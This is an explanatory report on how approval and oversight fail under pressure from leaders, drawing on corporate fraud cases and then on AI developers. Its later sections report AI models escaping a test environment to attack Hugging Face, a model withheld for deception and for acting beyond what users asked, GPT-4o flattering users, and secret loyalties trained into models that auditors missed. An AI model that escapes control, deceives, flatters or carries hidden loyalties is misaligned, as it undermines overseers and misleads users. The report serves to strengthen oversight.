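In open-source software, one unpaid volunteer may be the only approver of code that runs on millions of machines. Lasse Collin was that volunteer for XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following spring, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and one wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health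 problems had limited what he could do. By early 2023, Jia Tan could merge changes directly and publish releases.

Jia Tan put a backdoor into the February and March 2024 releases. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few stable ones.

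Nobody has publicly established who ran the accounts, but investigators suspect that the complaints and the patches came from the same attacker. If so, the attacker combined several of the pressures above: a false consensus among users, a reputation built on two years of real help, and Collin's tiredness and wish for relief. Collin did not knowingly approve anything harmful, but he gave approval rights to someone who had apparently earned them, and the attacker then no longer needed his approval for each change.

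The attacker also disguised the malicious code as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository. A reviewer who read every change in the repository would have missed the script.

An AI developer can verify its employees' identities, so a stranger like Jia Tan is less likely to gain approval rights. But it may well have a reward configuration that only one overworked engineer understands, and colleagues may well urge that engineer to give a helpful newcomer approval rights. Adding an approver should therefore require the consent of someone who doesn't benefit from faster approvals. A company should also treat a long queue for a single approver as a security problem.

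### From students and nurses to engineers

The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to AI developers. Asch's participants had just met the people around them and would probably never see them again. An engineer who refuses a manager's request risks months or years of worse assignments, so the pressure may be stronger than it was in the laboratory. But an engineer usually knows the material, can take a day to think and can ask a colleague. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's hospital study had similar conditions, and most of them refused.

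The dice and bribery games probably exaggerate collusion because they paid cash for cheating, with no risk of punishment. Leib and colleagues also found less lying outside the laboratory. People held back when cheating harmed third parties, but this restraint may be weaker among approvers at AI developers because the users a biased model would mislead are distant and hard to picture.

Comparisons between conditions within an experiment are more useful than its totals. The same kinds of people behaved very differently when they had an ally, a private way to answer or a fixed wage, and at least some of this probably applies to engineers. Google's studies are closest to the setting, but they cover ordinary changes by authors who mostly meant well. For more direct evidence, a developer could have a manager order a harmless but plainly improper change, with the board's knowledge, and record how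 many approvers refuse. This would involve deceiving staff, and the developer should tell them in advance that such drills happen.

### How Google's remedies hold up

For engineers who feel unable to reject a manager's request, Barrett and colleagues propose independent audits and a way to escalate to a security team later. Adkins and colleagues would not let anyone skip review because of seniority.

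Escalation gives the approver a second authority to turn to. Milgram's participants stopped when two authorities disagreed, but they heard the disagreement while they could still act on it. An approver who escalates after approving a change has already consented, and may be reluctant to admit that approving it was a mistake. Letting the approver put a change on hold while the security team reviews it would involve the same people before the approver consents. The security team also has to be outside the manager's control, and the approver needs protection from reprisals.

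Independent audits address collusion more directly, because the pairs who cheated in the laboratory knew that nobody would check. Random re-measurement was also among the changes that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. Barrett and colleagues advise requiring a structured reason for sensitive actions, such as a ticket number, so that software can check it against the records. For training data, the reason could include the name of whoever asked for the change. An auditor would then see that the head of post-training had asked for the 300 examples, which the file's history alone would not show. A manager who wanted to hide the request could still tell the engineer to leave the name out, but would then be asking a subordinate to falsify a record.

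The rule against exempting senior people from change approval is necessary but weak on its own. It requires an approver to review a director's change but doesn't make the approver more willing to reject it. Reviewers at Google said they relied on an author's standing when they could see it. The rule would be more effective if the system chose the approver at random from another reporting line.

Adkins and colleagues also recommend writing down in advance when approvers may refuse, so that a refusal rests on policy and causes fewer hard feelings. Code authors in the study by Egelman and colleagues resented demands that went beyond the style guide or came without a reason. A written rule does not guarantee that an approver will refuse, since most of Hofling's nurses complied despite having both a rule and a dose limit in front of them. The rule helps more when an approver can show it to a colleague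 before answering the manager.

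## When the order comes from the top: cases from other industries

A refusal by a nurse or student in these experiments was final, but an executive who is refused can ask someone else, change the rule or make the change personally. Auditors call this management override, in which senior managers set aside controls they are supposed to uphold.

### Why auditors presume the risk everywhere

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that much of the world uses. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers financial years starting on or after December 15, 2026, requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a fraud risk, regardless of their opinion of the managers. The level of risk varies, but the IAASB considers it "present in all entities". The standard applies to organizations of every size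 and type, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025).

The presumption makes sense because override makes the evidence auditors normally rely on less reliable. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American equivalent, points out that managers can override controls that appear to work well, and can direct employees to commit fraud or ask for their help. A developer could show an auditor 10,000 properly approved changes, and the auditor would still not know how the process worked when the chief executive wanted a change. Asking managers doesn't help much either. The IAASB expects such questions to uncover fraud by employees more often than fraud by the managers themselves.

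Auditors therefore have to run certain tests in every audit. They examine accounting entries, especially those made at the end of a reporting period, review earlier estimates for signs of bias, and ask whether large, unusual transactions had a real business purpose. They must also make some of their checks unpredictable. An auditor of training data could similarly look at edits merged just before a training run or outside the usual process, even with no reason to suspect anyone.

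The IAASB also says that when one person dominates a small organization, requiring that person's authorization can reduce fraud by employees, but the person can also override controls more easily. A chief executive who personally signs off every model release creates both effects.

### How often the boss is involved

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 cases, published between 1998 and 2007, in which the SEC accused an American company of falsifying its accounts. COSO, a body sponsored by accounting and auditing associations, commissioned the study. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%. The finance chief is the person best placed to reject a chief executive's false figures, yet these percentages imply that the SEC named both in 48% of cases, up from 32% in COSO's previous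 study.

These are allegations, and the SEC may prefer to pursue senior people. They also don't show how often chief executives try to falsify accounts, since every company in the sample had allegedly done it. Comparisons with similar companies not accused of fraud are more useful. The two groups' boards differed surprisingly little, so a board that looks independent on paper may not offer much protection. Among the accused companies, 26% changed auditors between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of the others. Some of those auditors may have left by choice, but reviewer shopping would produce this pattern.

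Finance chiefs might take part in accounting manipulation for the money or because the chief executive pressures them. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, compared the two explanations using American cases disclosed between 1982 and 2005. Finance chiefs at the companies that manipulated their accounts had share-based incentives much like those of their peers. The chief executives had stronger incentives and more power than their peers, and the SEC described them as having orchestrated the scheme more often than it did the finance chiefs. Feng and colleagues conclude that finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure, although the study had to assume that the finance chiefs knew about the manipulation.

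One proposal is to give boards more say in hiring and evaluating finance chiefs. Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?* quotes a researcher who says that some companies have the finance chief report directly to the audit committee, but that this is difficult in practice.

The broadest figures cover ordinary workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) draws on 2,402 cases investigated by members of ACFE, an association of fraud examiners. The investigators named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, second only to a lack of controls. That share was almost the same for employees, managers and executives, so "override" here includes anyone who got around a control. The culprit's rank made a much bigger difference to how long the fraud lasted and how much it cost.

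| Culprit | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Executives handle larger sums, which probably explains part of the difference in losses. It less easily explains why their frauds lasted almost three times as long as employees'. Two or more people took part in 49% of all the cases, so a required second signature would sometimes have come from an accomplice.

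### WorldCom: refusals that someone else worked around

WorldCom was a large American telephone company whose chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had promised investors double-digit growth. From 1999 to 2002, its staff made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) traces the scheme to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and the controller, David Myers, who ran the accounts under him. The three investigators joined the board after the fraud came out. They could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, and found no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about the largest set of entries.

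WorldCom set money aside to pay other networks for carrying its calls. Myers had staff "release" some of these reserves, which made costs look lower. When the reserves ran short, Sullivan had staff record $3.5 billion of running costs as long-term investments. The scheme needed cooperation from several accounting groups, but the controls on any single entry were very weak. Accountants would post entries of hundreds of millions of dollars on a spoken or emailed instruction. The only support on file for one $239 million entry was a Post-it Note with the number on it.

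A few people refused. In April 2000, Myers and his colleague Buddy Yates asked Timothy Schneberger, who managed some of the company's international costs, to release $370 million. He refused, and wouldn't give them the account number they needed to do it themselves. Betty Vinson, an accountant in Yates's department, got the number from a junior analyst in Schneberger's group by saying she had spoken to Schneberger. Her department then posted the entry. The next quarter, Schneberger refused again and the department posted $374 million without him. By the end of the year it had released another $170 million, apparently without asking his group.

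Steven Brabbs, a finance director in Britain, had a similar experience with a $33.6 million entry. He questioned it for months, refused to put it in the British unit's official books, flagged it on a slide he showed Ebbers, and raised it with the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. None of this exposed the scheme. When an employee at another unit refused to lower reported costs without evidence, Myers threatened to fly in and make the entry himself.

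Many more people had doubts but went along. They told the investigators that they feared for their jobs and knew of no independent person to approach. Sullivan could also plausibly tell anyone who saw only one unit's accounts that the company as a whole had enough in reserve. According to the Department of Justice, WorldCom promoted Vinson and her colleague Troy Normand in January 2002. By October the SEC had sued both, and each pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

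The internal auditors ended the fraud, even though their department reported partly to Sullivan. When they started reviewing network costs in 2001, Myers told the accounting system's access administrator to keep them out of the area where headquarters made its adjustments, and the administrator complied. In spring 2002, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began examining the supposed investments. Sullivan asked her to postpone the work, but she continued and went to the board's audit committee. The board soon fired Sullivan, Myers resigned, and WorldCom announced the false entries on June 25. A court later sentenced Ebbers to 25 years in prison.

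Cooper's success is good evidence for having a route to the board, but the timing helped. Ebbers had resigned in April, so the committee did not have to confront a sitting chief executive it trusted. Earlier objectors faced a board that Beresford and colleagues describe as passive and reliant on Ebbers and Sullivan.

### FTX: an exemption written into the code

At FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, the override was a software change. Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, which held customers' money, and the trading firm Alameda Research. If an ordinary customer's losses grew too large, FTX's software automatically sold their holdings. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023 that Bankman-Fried had told him and another engineer, Nishad Singh, to exempt Alameda from these automatic sales.

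The change, made on July 31, 2019, added a setting called "allow_negative" that let Alameda's balance fall below zero, so the firm could in effect withdraw other customers' money. The same day, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's. Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion.

Only a few people had to cooperate, and their refusal would have mattered most. Wang ran the technology, and Singh became head of engineering. Wang also owned 10% of Alameda, so he was a poor check on a change that benefited it. He testified that he questioned Bankman-Fried when Alameda's debt exceeded FTX's revenue, but accepted the explanation that Alameda's holdings of FTX's own digital token covered the gap.

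*The Wall Street Journal* reported that staff at LedgerX, a smaller exchange that FTX had bought, found the exemption in 2022, months before FTX collapsed. Their boss raised it with Singh, one of the people responsible for it. A LedgerX risk officer who had raised the issue lost her job that August, although the reporting does not establish that she lost it for raising the issue.

FTX failed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. Wang and Singh pleaded guilty, testified against him and avoided prison. Prosecutors showed the jury the 2019 code change, which the repository had kept with its date. FTX's engineers had had access to the same record for three years, but it gave no protection until someone outside the company had a reason to check it.

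### Volkswagen: objections that went up the chain

Volkswagen's engineers realized in 2006 that their new diesel engine could not meet American pollution limits and still sell well. They developed software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls up for them, then down again on the road. Regulators call such software a defeat device, and it is illegal.

Volkswagen admitted in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 guilty plea that some engineers, supported by their immediate supervisors, had objected to the software. The question went up to a more senior manager. At a meeting in about November 2006, he heard how the software worked, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. The disagreements continued into 2007, when another senior manager let the project proceed.

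The engineers noticed the problem and objected, and their supervisors backed them. The dispute reached someone above the team, as a good escalation process would require, but the escalation failed because that person wanted the car on the market.

The cars also needed approval from the federal Environmental Protection Agency and California's air regulator. Both agencies were independent of Volkswagen and had full power to refuse, but they relied on laboratory tests, which the software was designed to pass. In the earlier model's terms, r was high and d was close to zero. An outside approver that tests an AI model only under conditions the developer can predict has the same weakness.

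Road tests exposed the cars. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. The regulators pressed the company for an explanation and would not certify its 2016 diesel models without one. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied supervisors' instructions and told California's regulator that the cars behaved differently on the road. The company admitted using the device two weeks later.

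Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, and US courts sent two of its employees to prison, including James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software. The company also admitted that supervisors had told engineers in 2012 to destroy a document explaining the software, and that dozens of employees deleted files in 2015 as the truth was coming out.

### Twitter: a lawful order from an owner

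The evidence about Twitter is weaker because it comes from journalists' unnamed sources rather than a court. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and became its only director. On February 12, 2023, a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew about three times as many views as one of Musk's. *Platformer*, a technology newsletter, reported that Musk's cousin messaged engineers at 2:36 the next morning asking for urgent help, and that about 80 people worked on the problem. By its account, they changed the ranking software so that Musk's posts bypassed its usual filters and were boosted by a factor of up to 1,000.

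Musk called the story bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. But many users saw their feeds fill with his posts that Monday, and he joked publicly about adjusting the algorithm.

*Platformer* did not report that anyone refused. The week before, it had reported that Musk fired an engineer who told him his view counts were falling because public interest in him had declined. Anyone who disagreed with the change had no board to appeal to. They also had no obvious rule to cite, since a private owner may generally promote his own posts, whereas an objector at WorldCom, FTX or Volkswagen could point to a law.

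Many orders to make an AI model favour its owner could be just as lawful, so an approver would have little to cite against them except the company's published promises about the model. Musk founded an AI developer, xAI, the following month.

The change at Twitter took about a day and became public about a day later. If each of 80 people had an independent 5% chance of talking to a reporter, the earlier disclosure formula gives a 98% chance that at least one would. But many people at WorldCom also had suspicions, and that secret lasted for years, so headcount is only part of the explanation. Twitter's staff had been through months of mass layoffs and may have felt little loyalty. They could also all see what the change was for, whereas most of WorldCom's accountants saw only their own part of the books.

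### Nuclear launch: approval that cannot judge the order

American nuclear launch procedures are an extreme case of a chief executive's authority. A president who decides to launch proves his identity with a code, and the military sends a short encrypted order to the crews. In an underground launch center, two officers compare the order with sealed codes from a safe and turn their keys if the codes match. The officers are asked to confirm that the order is authentic, but not to judge whether it is wise.

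The system also tolerates refusals. Five crews share control of a squadron of up to 50 missiles, and Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained that any two crews can launch all of them. At least four crews would therefore have to refuse to prevent a launch. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the probability of preventing it would be 19%. If a launch required all five crews to consent, the same officers would have a 97% chance of preventing it.

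In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, though he had not refused any order. Its position was that a launch officer did not need to know what safeguards existed above him. A board of inquiry found that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975.

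Military law requires officers to refuse a clearly illegal order, as Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told senators in 2017. When one of them asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he didn't know exactly.

This design has a serious argument behind it, because missiles could arrive within half an hour and an enemy who expected the crews to debate the order might be less afraid of retaliation. That argument doesn't apply to an AI developer, which loses only money and perhaps some ground to a competitor if it holds up a training run for a day. But a developer can easily build the same kind of check by accident. If approvers mainly ask whether the chief executive really requested a change, they will approve it once that is confirmed, and their approval will show only that the order was authentic.

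### What approval can still do

An approver who gets an order from a superior may be able to stop the change, delay it, become a witness to it, or make sure it leaves a record.

| Case | Stop | Delay | Witnesses | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | No, others posted the entries | Very little | Yes, inside the company | Yes, in the accounts and emails |
| FTX | No | No sign of it | Yes, at the trial | Yes, in the code history |
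| Volkswagen | Only when regulators withheld approval in 2015 | Not for long enough to matter | Yes, after almost nine years | Partly, as staff destroyed documents |
| Twitter | No | No sign of it | Yes, within about two days | Leaked messages |
| Nuclear launch | Only if nearly all the crews refuse | Minutes at most | Yes, if they survive | Yes, but probably too late |

Inside the companies, nobody whose job depended on the leadership stopped the change by withholding consent. Schneberger came closest, because he had an account number the others needed. His refusal would have been more effective if he had been the only person able to release the number, or if the accounting system had rejected entries to his accounts without his approval. An AI developer can enforce this kind of control in software, provided the executive ordering the change cannot have the rule changed.

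Witnesses and records did better, but only when someone outside the reporting line used them. The audit committee did so at WorldCom, prosecutors at FTX, regulators at Volkswagen and a reporter at Twitter. They were also slow. The fraud at WorldCom and the exemption at FTX each lasted about three years, long enough for an AI developer to train several generations of models, some of them on the output of earlier ones.

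Records also need protection from the people they incriminate. Managers at WorldCom told staff to keep certain subjects out of email, and supervisors at Volkswagen ordered a document destroyed. FTX's code history survived because the software saved every change automatically. An approval log is safest when the system records approvals automatically and sends a copy somewhere executives cannot delete it.

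Delay played little part in these cases, although it may be the most practical of the four for an ordinary engineer. Asking for two more days of testing is less confrontational than refusing, and it gives other people time to find out. Delay would have made little difference to Volkswagen's engine, which took years to develop, but it could matter a great deal for a system prompt that someone wants to change overnight.

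### Refusals that leave no trace

These cases became famous because the controls failed, so they cannot show how often approval works. Suppose executives give 100 improper orders. Approvers object to 60, and the executives quietly drop them. The other 40 go through, and half of those come to light. The public record would then contain 20 cases, all of them failures of approval, even though approval had stopped 60% of the orders. The record would also omit the 20 orders that went through and were never discovered. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

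Feng and colleagues found that companies that manipulated their accounts had lost finance chiefs at an unusually high rate in the three years before the manipulation began. This is weak evidence that some finance chiefs lost their jobs for refusing to take part and were replaced by someone more willing. They might also have left because the business was in trouble. If they did refuse, they protected themselves and delayed the fraud, but did not prevent it.

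One publicly documented case, at Twitter, ended better. In December 2022, Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's internal systems for a series of articles. Security employees worried that this would violate a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so they arranged for staff to look things up for the writers instead. In a 2024 letter to Congress, FTC chair Lina Khan described the episode and wrote that the employees had been right to be concerned. They could cite a binding order from an outside regulator, and they offered Musk another way to get the articles written. The episode became public only because the FTC was already investigating Twitter and could question its staff under oath.

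## Approval and leadership at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, Enron and the blood-testing company Theranos as precedents for what an executive might do at an AI developer. They think executives need particular scrutiny because companies restrain them less than other insiders. Senior leaders can often set security controls aside, as in the management override that auditors worry about. They can also explain unusual access as a business need and may influence the internal reviews that should catch tampering. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to tamper to be greatest if AI suddenly becomes much more capable, because whoever controls such a model could use it to sway policy and public debate.

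They still rank nation-states as the most likely attackers, because governments have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders of all kinds as moderately likely attackers, partly because the threat of prosecution deters them. They also warn about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with training data and model weights and attract less attention than executives do. An engineer may be able to make the change alone, whereas an executive will usually need help from one of these employees.

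In May 2026, Banerjee ranked company leaders alongside state actors as the top concerns, partly because of when attacks are likely to happen. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, an attacker could tell an automated researcher to train a loyalty into a model, which could then pass it on to its successors. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until then, and expects senior leaders to be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. Replacing engineers with AI also leaves fewer people who might refuse to help.

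The same argument is partly reassuring because every secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and Banerjee counts only about 25 high-priority suspects, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Testers could check a model for favoritism towards each of them, but at an AI developer the list would have to include the testers' own chief executive.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also names AI company executives as possible beneficiaries. It notes that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that auditors who can only question the model and read its answers don't detect them, so at least part of the technique exists. The case against executives in particular is based on their opportunities and on comparisons with corporate fraud.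 Events at AI developers so far are better evidence on the narrower question of how approval works when leaders have a stake in the decision.

### Two prompt edits at xAI

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. He also said that Musk had played no part and that the company removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

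If Babuschkin was right, one employee could rewrite a widely used model's system prompt without anyone's approval. The edit also shows that a change can favor the boss even if the boss didn't order it. The employee apparently guessed what the company would want, and a teammate asked to approve the edit might well have guessed the same.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the prompt of xAI's Grok account on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that the person had, without authorization, instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's existing code review process for prompt changes.

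The company did not name the person or explain how they made the edit. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, so people speculated that he was involved, but nobody has published evidence of it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review process failed to stop a lone insider or someone with the authority to ignore it.

### Whether xAI's fixes held

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It published the prompts within days.

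In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line and later apologized. It blamed a separate update to the code that fed Grok instructions. That update was live for 16 hours and, it said, had restored old wording, including a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

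As xAI had promised, publishing its prompts let anyone read the new line and see when it had appeared. But xAI chose which prompts to publish, and it blamed code outside them. The company did not call the July changes unauthorized, so its new checks may have worked as designed and let them through. Musk, xAI's owner, had spent weeks complaining that Grok repeated the mainstream media, so an approver there had good reason to think he wanted a blunter Grok.

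Later reporting made Musk's influence on Grok clearer. On July 10, 2025, he apologized on X for an "idiotic" answer in which Grok had called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilization, and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility rates. In September, *The New York Times* reported on a test that put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By July 11, the answers to more than half had moved to the right.

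All this was lawful, as was the reported boosting of Musk's posts at Twitter, and much of it was public. The ICML paper treats loyalties that a company discloses as a problem for governance, market pressure and public scrutiny, and describes only hidden ones as alarming. If xAI had produced the same tilt in the answers with 300 unpublished preference examples, *The New York Times* could still have measured it but could not have traced it to a dated line of text.

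The ICML paper also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description matches Grok 4. In July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts when asked for its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behavior, found no instruction for it in the prompt, and thought it was probably unintended. If so, there was no edit for an approver to reject, and only someone testing the finished model could have caught the behavior.

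### OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important models before release. Some members therefore worked for a different company from the people whose models they reviewed. People bypassed the board's review in at least one case and allegedly in others.

The best-documented case is a test that Microsoft ran in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that the test used a version of GPT-4 and did not have the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

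The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the company's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the GPT-4 Turbo model did not need to go to the joint board. Murati asked the top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

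Murati repeated the second account under oath. In recorded testimony that jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI saw in spring 2026, she said that what Altman had told her about the legal department was not true. Her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but it is still one participant's account of a private conversation.

OpenAI has relied on the law firm WilmerHale's review of the directors' decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. According to the company's summary, the directors acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the summary does not settle what Altman told Murati.

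If her account is right, it shows an easy way to bypass an independent approver. Overruling the board would have meant a conflict with Microsoft's members. Saying that the model did not need review avoided that conflict, and the tactic would have worked if Murati had not checked. ISO's rule on hazard analysis guards against the same tactic, and an AI developer could similarly let its release board decide which models the board reviews.

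### Testers who thought GPT-4o seemed off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published a frank account of what went wrong.

One cause was that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to like agreement. The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with some users, but some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said it seemed slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

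Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that the testers had not specifically flagged flattery and were more concerned about tone and style. In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior had found the version too eager to validate users, and that staff had opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. In both accounts, people noticed that something was wrong, but they could not block the version because their role was advisory and they had no measurement to counter the favorable ones.

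OpenAI said it would start treating problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. This could make a hidden change much easier to block, because an approver who thinks 300 preference examples look odd may have only that impression as evidence, while the author can easily produce a chart showing that users prefer the result.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 had put a different kind of pressure on its testers. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI compressed its main safety tests into about a week and planned the launch party before knowing the results. A spokesperson said that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests may well have been adequate, but testers who knew about the party would also have known which result their colleagues were hoping for.

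### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened *New York Times* article, reports that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. In emails the *Times* saw, they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

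The emails are good evidence that the employees gave the warning and that executives cited the schedule, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), another version of the article, summarizes the company's reply as a commitment to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems. Executives at a large AI developer must also receive many warnings, and reporters look for the ones that came true.

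OpenAI's technical report shows that better monitoring might not have been enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into a customer's environment at the technology company Modal Labs. In the earlier model, d was high enough on both dates. Either nobody with the authority to stop the evaluation heard about the problem, or they heard and let it run.

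Complaints of this kind predate the 2026 models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired them for allegedly mishandling confidential information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three researchers say that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. *Controversy swirls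 at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

Nothing in the letter suggests that the three lost their jobs for refusing to approve a change, and a company may have good reasons to enforce confidentiality. But an approver deciding whether to object will estimate the harm they would suffer for it, P in the earlier inequality, partly from what happened to colleagues. If staff cannot tell which conduct led to a dismissal, they will probably overestimate the risk of doing anything similar. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing clear rules about what employees may share and with whom.

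### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said that the passages allowing these conversations were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

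This fairly elaborate approval process drew on several departments with different expertise, and some of the approvers would probably have met ISO's I2 level of independence from the authors. Based on the earlier figures, four statistically independent reviewers would let a bad rule through only about 7% of the time. Reuters' account fits two possible explanations for why bad rules were approved anyway. One is that the reviewers were not independent, because all of them worked for a company that badly wanted its chatbots to be engaging. The other is that nobody read all 200 pages closely and each department relied on the others.

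Most of the evidence about leadership's role comes from a lawsuit. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta staff had objected to how freely the company's AI companions (chatbots with invented personalities) talked about sex, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pushed for looser limits. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In January 2026, internal documents became public in the New Mexico attorney general's lawsuit against Meta. They indicate that senior child-safety staff had warned against romantic companions that portrayed minors. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg favored fewer restrictions than staff had proposed. Another message indicates that safety staff had pressed to let parents turn the companions off, but managers of the AI group refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision.

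The same documents record that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, and a plaintiff does choose which documents to file. Still, the messages are closer to direct evidence of a chief executive settling a safety dispute than anything public about the xAI prompt edits. Employees who wanted parental controls were arguing with managers who said Zuckerberg had already decided, and an approver in that position cannot easily check whether he had.

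### The model OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

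Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a setback for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

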